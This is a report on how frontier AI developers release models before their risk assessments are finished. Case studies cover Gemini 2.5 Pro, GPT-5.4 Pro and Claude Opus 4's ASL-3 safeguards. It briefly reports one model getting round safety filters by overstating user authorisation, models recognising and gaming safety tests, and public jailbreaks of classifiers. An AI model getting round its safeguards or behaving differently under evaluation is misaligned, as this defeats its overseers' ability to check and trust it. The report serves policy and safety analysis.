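# Operating a frontier AI model while its risk assessment is still unfinished

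## What a risk assessment contains and which parts can be unfinished

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Their developers examine each new one for dangerous abilities and behaviour, but may put it to use before they have finished that work, published it or let anyone else check it. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have dealt with similar situations for decades, but the rules for AI are new.

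On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a large language model, for general sale. For a buyer who wanted to know whether anyone had found it safe, the nearest thing to an answer was its system card, a developer's public report on one model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from a model acting against its developers' intentions as "low", where it had previously written "very low". It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it sold the model with filters against that use. On one test, of whether the model could run a covert influence campaign, it reached no verdict. The assessment is a collection of judgments, some firmer than others, and Anthropic made most of them itself.

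### The steps of an assessment

A risk assessment is all the work behind such judgments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes the general sequence from international safety standards: plan the work, identify the risks, analyse how likely and how severe they are, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce the unacceptable ones to an acceptable level. AI developers have added their own kinds of tests to this outline.

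A risk assessment starts with threat models, which are plausible routes from an AI model to severe harm. A threat that the developer leaves out at this stage will probably go untested later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common threats it lists are cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve developers also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one at a model that could replace the few world-class specialists needed for a novel weapon.

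The next part of a risk assessment is testing what the model can do. Some tests are automated, and others need people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model and grade what they receive. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much the model improves people's performance at a task. Anthropic ran most of its weapons tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, a little above the 0.80 at which Anthropic treats a result as notable. Among the human graders, two chemistry experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4, and a disagreement like that still has to be interpreted.

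A capable model may also do harm that nobody requested, so developers separately test for deception, sabotage and disregard of limits. Anthropic runs automated audits and monitors the model's use in the company's own work. The monitoring caught cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses.

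Safeguards need their own tests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that a company must test a model both with and without its safeguards, using examples from models that are now long out of date. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have missed this difference. A refusal test alone would have rated o1 the same as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though Gemini answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly and so would have revealed less to someone who got past its refusals.

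After the tests, someone judges the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability tests alone do not measure risk, which also depends on who uses the model, with which tools, and how well the filters hold. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make this judgment work inside the company that wants to sell the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, makes the final determination, according to the company's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards suffice, according to the policy passages in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

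The developer then publishes some or all of its conclusions. Anthropic issues a system card with each major release and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report covering all its models.

Outside review usually comes last. A body independent of the developer examines the assessment and judges whether the developer's whole argument holds up. Outside testing is narrower and gives the developer another result to weigh, as METR did for Anthropic when it tested Mythos 5.1's research abilities for the September card. The independence of outside assessors is a concern. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence from early AI audits that the developer often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely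 independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

### Five ways it can be unfinished

Any of these steps may still be unfinished when people start using the model, and the fix depends on how the step is unfinished.

A risk assessment may be unfinished because the developer never ran one of the tests. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That may be sensible. The developer can fill this gap by running the test or publishing its reason for omitting it. Until it does, nobody has grounds to assume a good result.

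A developer may also have run the test and kept the results to itself. Bowen and colleagues complained that, for Llama 3.1, Meta offered one vague sentence about weapons risk and no results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a published safety report. In such cases the work is already done, so publishing it takes little effort and a short deadline is a fair demand.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer skipped a safety test or ran it without publishing the results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models, presumably including many small ones, that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. The companies may have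 tested others privately. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint about OpenAI by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In May 2026 OpenAI had committed to rating each new model for "loss of control", the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, but it then published no such rating for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law, which does not establish whether it made the assessment. Outsiders should therefore first ask a silent developer for a list of the tests it ran.

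A test may also have used an earlier version of the model. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for weapons risk generally worked with a snapshot saved partway through training. Anthropic had removed the trained refusals from it, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. Anthropic described this snapshot as representative, but two pages before explaining this, it wrote that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. Readers had to continue past that statement to learn which version the experts had used. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5 by running its final rounds of safety tests on the version it released. Where that is impractical, the developer can repeat a sample of the tests on the final version and show that the scores agree.

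The same worry arises on a larger scale when an assessment relies on an earlier one, because its conclusion has to change when the earlier conclusion does. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on the new model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. By September 1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

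A test can be inconclusive even when the developer runs the right one on the right version of the model. In the influence-campaign test, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test was no longer hard enough to distinguish strong models from stronger ones, and its targets were simulated people. Repeating such a test would not help, so the developer needs either a better test or safeguards that would be adequate if the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic chose the second option for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

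Finally, the assessment may lack an outside review of the developer's conclusion. Anthropic finished a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and the review by METR (2026) appeared on March 12. Outside reviewers may disagree with the developer. METR also reviewed a different Anthropic report from the same month as the sabotage report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk may still have been very low. A developer cannot fill this gap alone, because it has to give access to someone it does not control. The timing of a review matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and nobody can recall them. CAISI, the US government's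 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 after it had been released and people already had copies, and found that it had probably been the strongest of its kind at cyberattack tasks.

### Evidence that only use can supply

A strict rule would be to finish everything first. Part of the evidence, however, does not exist until people use the model.

Rare behaviour is the simplest case because the chance of detecting it can be calculated. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, the top of the range that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1. A tester who samples 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of seeing the behaviour at least once. For a 95% chance, the tester needs roughly 30,000 responses, and they have to resemble real work. In a service that produces ten million responses a day, the behaviour would occur about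 1,000 times daily.

Tests may not resemble real work, since models increasingly recognise them as tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to near the level of American models in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will not correct the resulting error.

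Real attackers also provide evidence that a laboratory can only imitate. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on commercial models from seven companies, and note that red teaming regularly misses failures before release. Some harms also build up slowly. They mention a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT had given harmful advice. A test of a few exchanges is poorly suited to detecting harm that develops this way. After release, developers can collect records of where a model is used, what people do with it, and what incidents occur. All three kinds of record are patchy because reporting is largely voluntary.

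Developers can also learn about a model without putting it on general sale. Anthropic found the rare workarounds in Mythos 5.1 by watching its own staff use the model. Employees are not attackers, so a limited release to selected customers can provide further information. A developer can also begin with safeguards that are deliberately too broad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that favoured coverage over precision and promised to refine them afterwards, so the burden of the uncertainty fell on legitimate users whose requests were blocked. Internal use also carries risks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, where outsiders know least about how decisions on their use are made.

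### Measuring the gap

Internal use is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without release. Release means making the model available outside the company, either to everyone or to selected customers. Assessment latency is the time from a model's first use, including internal use, to the completion of its risk assessment. The release interval is the time from one significant release to the same developer's next.

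| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Staff start using Model A in their own work |
| April 20 | The developer releases Model A with a system card; one uplift trial is still running |
| June 5 | The trial ends and the developer publishes its final conclusion |
| July 1 | The developer releases Model B |
| August 28 | An outside body publishes its review of Model A's assessment |

The assessment latency is 180 days, of which 130 fall after release. A developer that measured only up to its own conclusion would report 96 days. The release interval is 72 days, so Model B has been on sale for 58 days when the review of Model A arrives. Real intervals can be shorter. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came out 39 days apart.

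Between March 1 and August 28, people rely on a model whose risk assessment is incomplete. Somebody has to decide what safeguards and disclosures the developer must provide in the meantime, who can enforce this, and what happens to the model if the result is late or bad. AI companies have mostly decided these things for themselves, one release at a time.

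## Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro: released without a published safety report

Google published no model card when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model launched on March 25, 2025, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), a page from Promptfoo, a company that tests AI models for security flaws. People could use it through Google's developer website and the Gemini Advanced service. It was one of the strongest models in the world, and *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reported that it led Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people choose between the answers of two anonymous models.

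On April 2 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a model card. The spokesperson had mentioned development evaluations, which track a model during and after training, and assurance evaluations, in which staff outside the development team check its behaviour, largely against Google's content rules. Neither term clearly covers dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, which Google tests under a separate policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The spokesperson also did not make clear whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

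Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after the model's launch. A long table in the card compares the model's abilities with those of its competitors. The only safety results are five automated scores, each given as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of content rules in text fell by 3.6%. Google listed Frontier Safety Framework tests among its evaluations but gave no results for them, and wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound preachy when it did.

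Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". He offered two possible explanations, reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by the time it published the card, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users. Google also kept some of its safety findings for a separate audit, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025).

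Google published the dangerous-capability results by May 9, at most 45 days after launch, in an updated and much longer edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It found that the model had not reached any of its main capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. But the model had crossed an alert threshold for helping with major cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level as an early warning. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and it was speeding up work on safeguards and testing more often. This information would have been useful to people defending computer networks when the model launched in March.

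Even the longer edition was incomplete. Google had no dedicated test for whether the model had reached one of its thresholds, a substantial acceleration of AI research, so it based its answer of "likely no" on a related test. Outside testers had also examined weapons risks, including chemical risks that Google's own open-ended tests did not cover, but Google published only its internal results.

Neither edition gives a date for the dangerous-capability tests. In April, Google listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among the evaluations it had held "prior to release". In May it dropped those words and moved the tests to their own section. This may be ordinary editing, but Google also wrote in May that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under the framework, if a model stays below an alert threshold,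 Google assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled tests will reach the critical level. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its predecessor's results and tested it afterwards. Google's statements make it likely that it did the ordinary content-safety work but didn't publish it, while both of Bankston's explanations remain possible for the dangerous-capability tests.

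### Earlier promises, and the word "preview"

Nolan and Kahn contrasted the missing report with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations and, to the extent that disclosure was responsible, dangerous capabilities. In Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to be publicly transparent about how it carried out its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. It also promised to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in assessing its models. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

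Google has a case on timing, because none of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline for a report, whereas later European and Californian laws do. Its case on content is weaker. The White House pledge allowed a company to leave out dangerous capabilities only if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The April card left them out, but Google disclosed those results a few weeks later, so the card fell short of the pledge. Google's silence about government testers is also hard to reconcile with what it promised in Seoul.

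Google's treatment of the model also depended on its label. At launch, Google called the model "experimental", and TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) linked the missing model card to that status. Gülen reported that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. By mid-April, Google had changed the label to "preview". In May, it renamed the March version "Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for a newer version, "05-06". As a result, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" refers to different versions in the April and May editions of the card.

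A preview can reduce risk if the developer restricts it to a few thousand known testers, because fewer people can then misuse the model. Google limited some of what users of its preview could do but, as Kahn and Nolan noted, it was also making the model widely available to American college students. The risk depends on who can use a model and for what, whether or not the developer calls it a preview. If previews were exempt from reporting, a developer could postpone its report for as long as it called the model a preview.

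The May version also raised the question of how much a developer must retest when it changes a model. Google repeated its child-safety checks and some of its cybersecurity tests, and relied on the March results for the other dangerous capabilities. The May version solved 13 of 28 medium-difficulty cyberattack challenges, up from 11 for the March version, and both solved 4 of the 12 hard ones. Repeating cybersecurity tests was sensible because that was the one area where the model had already set off an alert. Google also disclosed which results it had carried over, so readers could judge the choice.

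### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released two products on March 5, 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking was its new general model, and GPT-5.4 Pro was a slower and far more expensive version for difficult tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) appeared the same day, with no section on Pro. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, drew attention to this on the online forum LessWrong. ("SOTA" stands for state of the art.)

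They argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and running cyberattacks. Their evidence was a set of general benchmarks. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 89.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, compared with 85.9% for Gemini and 84.0% for Claude. Gemini scored slightly higher on one exam taken without tools.

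None of these benchmarks measures dangerous ability directly. The claim that Pro would also lead on virology tests is an inference from its strength in science and reasoning. Pro was also compared with other companies' models, which leaves open how much more capable it is than GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version OpenAI had assessed.

They had more direct evidence about the previous generation. While evaluating a different model, they accidentally ran a biology test called LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro did about as well without tools as Opus 4.6 did with them. They could not check the result against OpenAI's own, because GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either. They guessed that it had been the strongest model on some biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses for the 56 days between its release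 on December 11, 2025 and the release of Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026.

The paper considers it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters against weapons requests also covered that model. The paper objects to the precedent of releasing a model without a published safety report and to the loss of information about what the best models can do.

A correction was added after readers commented. OpenAI had been releasing Pro versions without separate system cards since at least o3-pro in 2025, and other people had complained at the time. Pro was also probably the Thinking model with software around it that used more computing time, rather than a separate model.

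### Whether more computing time makes a new model

OpenAI explained how it assesses Pro models 49 days after it released GPT-5.4 Pro, when it launched GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5 with a setting called parallel test-time compute, and generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. OpenAI had reasoned the same way about o3-pro, referring readers to the card for o3.

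With parallel test-time compute, the system works on the same question several times at once and then selects or combines the results. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p and the system always recognises a correct answer, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n when it makes n attempts. For a task that the model gets right 10% of the time, ten attempts would raise the success rate to 65%. The real gain is usually smaller, because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and the system may choose a wrong answer, and there is no gain if the model cannot do the task at all.

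There is a good case for treating Pro as the same model as the ordinary version, since it has the same knowledge and trained refusals. A determined user could ask the ordinary version the same question many times and pick the best answer, so a proper assessment of that version should already cover such use. OpenAI had already classed GPT-5.4 Thinking as "High" in biology and cybersecurity, the level at which its policy requires special safeguards, and a somewhat higher score for Pro would not have changed that classification. For GPT-5, OpenAI had explicitly said that the biological classification applied with or without the parallel setting.

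OpenAI's own measurements show where this case holds and where it weakens. For GPT-5.5 it published some results for both versions:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level OpenAI compares with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge for making biological threats | below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the experts' consensus score |
| Biochemistry knowledge | 32.32% | 39.26% | a 30% jump from GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97% |
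| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

Once OpenAI stopped counting refusals as correct answers on the test of hands-on knowledge, Pro passed the expert level and the ordinary version did not. OpenAI reported Pro's score in one sentence and left it out of the chart. In biochemistry, Pro scored 8.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, while the ordinary version scored only 1.4 points higher. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a jump of 30% would call for further investigation. It measured the jump in percentage points, which put Pro far below the threshold, but as a proportion of the earlier score, Pro's gain was 27%. On the protein task, which the model could hardly do, extra attempts made no difference.

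The ordinary version's results are therefore good proxies for Pro's on some tests and poor ones on others. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially affect the risk. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI ran the biological tests on the Pro version because parallel computing can raise scores and the model was already close to the High threshold.

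The argument about determined users also holds only if the assessment included heavy use. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI described its capability results as a lower bound and wrote that longer runs or different supporting software could bring out more capability. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5, it found that performance on cyberattack tasks was still improving at the highest token limits it allowed. Those limits were 50 million tokens (small pieces of text) for each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for each attack on a simulated network.

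A developer can reasonably rely on the ordinary version's results when they are far below the next threshold. For GPT-5.4 Pro that was probably true of AI research, where OpenAI saw no plausible chance that the Thinking version would reach High. Cybersecurity is less clear because the Thinking version was already High, which left open whether Pro could reach the next level, "Critical". To rule out that level for GPT-5.5, OpenAI added tests with large amounts of computing time to the set it had used for GPT-5.4. The same tests would have been useful for GPT-5.4 Pro.

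OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from August 2026, describes a more general rule. OpenAI measures everyday safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens there, and capabilities at the highest, to find an upper limit. These capability tests would also cover a model like GPT-5.4 Pro, as long as the highest setting tested is at least as strong as the strongest one on sale.

In March 2026, OpenAI could have supplied most of the missing information in one paragraph. It could have said that GPT-5.4 Pro was the same model as GPT-5.4, listed the results it was carrying over, and explained why it thought they still applied. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had written of o3-pro that if the company skipped a full assessment because the results would not differ much, it should just say so.

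### Undone or unpublished

Several other releases left outsiders with the same uncertainty.

| Product | Release | Safety report | Gap | What outsiders could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Published later | Weeks | Whether the assessment was complete at launch |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16; dangerous-capability results by May 9 | 22 days; at most 45 | Whether the dangerous-capability tests came before launch |
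| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No end date | Whether it had crossed a risk threshold |
| xAI's Grok 4 | By July 17, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | At least 34 days | Which tests xAI had run before launch, and the results |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None of its own | No end date | Whether OpenAI had tested Pro separately |

Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks, is the simplest of these cases because OpenAI did publish a system card, though weeks after release. Readers cannot tell from a late card whether the company spent those weeks testing the tool or writing the card.

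OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 needed no report because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks, but the company also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose assessment had found some risks below the company's thresholds. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds. The existence of a stronger OpenAI model does not settle this, although it would help if OpenAI had shown that the stronger model's assessment covered everything GPT-4.1 could do, including anything it did better.

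xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave no such reason for Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a system card existed and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The Future of Life Institute later linked to an xAI card with August 20, 2025 in its file name. It contains results from public tests of biological, chemical and hacking knowledge, but does not rate the model under any safety framework. The card makes Hendrycks's statement more believable without showing that the tests came before the release. In the meantime users had found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions in response.

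In each of these cases, a list of completed tests would have shown whether the testing came before the release only if it included dates. Dates matter for the reports too. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, gives the date each card was last updated, such as November 18, 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro. An update date alone doesn't show how long a model was in use before its first card appeared.

These cases also suggest that a release should count as a new model for reporting if it lets people do more than the last assessed product did, or reaches many more people. The developer should then at least explain why the old results still apply. A small update might need only a sentence, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro would each have needed a reasoned statement on the day of release. This test is better than the companies' own criteria because those depend on descriptions the developer controls. Google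 relied on the model's stage of release, and OpenAI relied on a model's rank among its products or on its being the same underlying model.

Mahajan and a co-author proposed that an existing organisation test models itself rather than wait for developers. It would assign one to three people to prepare a standard set of tests that could start as soon as a model went on sale. The team would run the tests on every major model released without a substantial system card and publish a report on the risks of misuse and misalignment. It could begin with four existing tools, including a virology test and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The main obstacle was the cost of computing, which they thought funders would be interested in paying.

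Such a team would not need the developer's permission, and it could test the product that customers actually get. For GPT-5.4 Pro, it could have measured within days how far Pro was ahead of the Thinking version. But it would face the same refusals and filters as any customer, and these can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI gave American and British government testers versions of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. Without such access, an outside team would find it much harder to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous. It could also start only after the release, when people were already using the model.

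## Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards while a test result was uncertain

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 without knowing whether the model could give an amateur significant help in making a biological weapon. Unlike Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it published its test results with the release and explained what remained uncertain. It also gave the model stronger safeguards, though it was not sure the model needed them. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold for requiring them.

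### The ASL-3 standard

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), every model had to meet an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard, a set of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. All earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2, which mainly meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required deployment safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that could protect the weights against most attackers other than states that specifically targeted the company.

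A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed" it. It then had to check that the model did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

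### Why the tests could not exclude the threshold

Most of Anthropic's tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below a threshold. A high score does not prove that the model has crossed it. To establish that, Anthropic needed harder "rule-in" tests, which typically involve trials with people. It reported these results for Opus 4:

| Test | Result | Level Anthropic had set |
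|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model | 2.53 times the score without it | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.83 | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out; above 0.80 rules it in |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | The same |
| Virology questions with images | Above the experts' average | The experts' average, 22.1% |
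| Knowledge of biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 questions | 27 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | No complete success | Success with at least one pathogen |
| Questions about laboratory research | Human level on 3 of 4 sets | All 4 sets |

The results conflict, with one virology score above the rule-in level and the knowledge score well below its threshold. Two of the tests were also poor measures by then, because an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts on the image questions, and Anthropic considered the human grading of the knowledge questions unreliable.

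The planning trial came closest to a direct measurement. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each with a stated margin of 13 points. The ratio between the two scores, 2.53, was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

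That was reasonable with so few people. If the internet group had averaged 12%, the bottom of its range, the same 63% would have given a ratio above 5. If it had averaged 38%, the ratio would have been 1.7. The internet group actually averaged 25%, so the trial could not have shown a fivefold improvement, because even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many real attackers. More tests of this kind might not have resolved the uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that it did not know how help with a written plan translates into help in the real world, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. Most developers had even less evidence, and the Future of Life Institute's *Human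 uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

Anthropic also had to decide what counted as ruling the threshold out. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, both in the middle range where Anthropic's scheme called for additional evaluation. The planning trial had also used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect its conclusion to change, and it released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

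### The safeguards and their costs

The main interim safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Opus 4's replies and blocked dangerous material. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers targeted long, detailed help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone could look up.

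Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, prompting tricks that get past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a field. Such tricks were widely known for models protected only by trained refusals. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which the company tested an earlier version of the classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work. Anthropic warned that the classifiers on Opus 4 might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and it had set a lower target for wrongly blocked requests.

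Anthropic could retrain a classifier against a new jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. In one experiment, retraining cut the success rate of attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic still estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak could be available on up to one day in five.

The classifiers also blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic expected wrongful blocks to affect only a narrow range of requests, but the rates it published come from test sets, not ordinary use. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share of wrongful blocks rose from 17.9% to 21.5% after retraining. On a set of practical virology questions, the classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer in 72.3% of cases. This was intentional, but virologists ask similar questions in their work. Anthropic described the additional computing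 cost as "moderate" and gave no figure.

Anthropic exempted some customers from certain classifier blocks to reduce the burden on researchers. Staff checked by hand whether an organisation was legitimate, how good its security was and whether it had followed Anthropic's rules. They continued to monitor exempted customers and could turn the blocks back on. Anthropic did not publish how many customers applied or how long the checks took. An attacker could avoid the blocks by stealing an exempted customer's credentials, so Anthropic paid outside firms to watch for leaks.

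Anthropic offered bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 to people who reported universal jailbreaks. A skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find one could earn up to $520 an hour. The programme started before Opus 4 launched, with the new classifiers protecting the older Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic could test them without exposing the new model. The bounties and other tests revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic had remedies.

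These safeguards would not have helped if someone had stolen the weights and run the model without classifiers, so Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need longer to copy them and would be easier to catch. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under the standard.

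Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. According to its policy's change log, ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. Previously, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change may have been reasonable, since those threats are very hard to stop, but a company's commitment to a standard is weaker than it seems if the company can relax the standard shortly before having to meet it.

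### Assuming the danger is real

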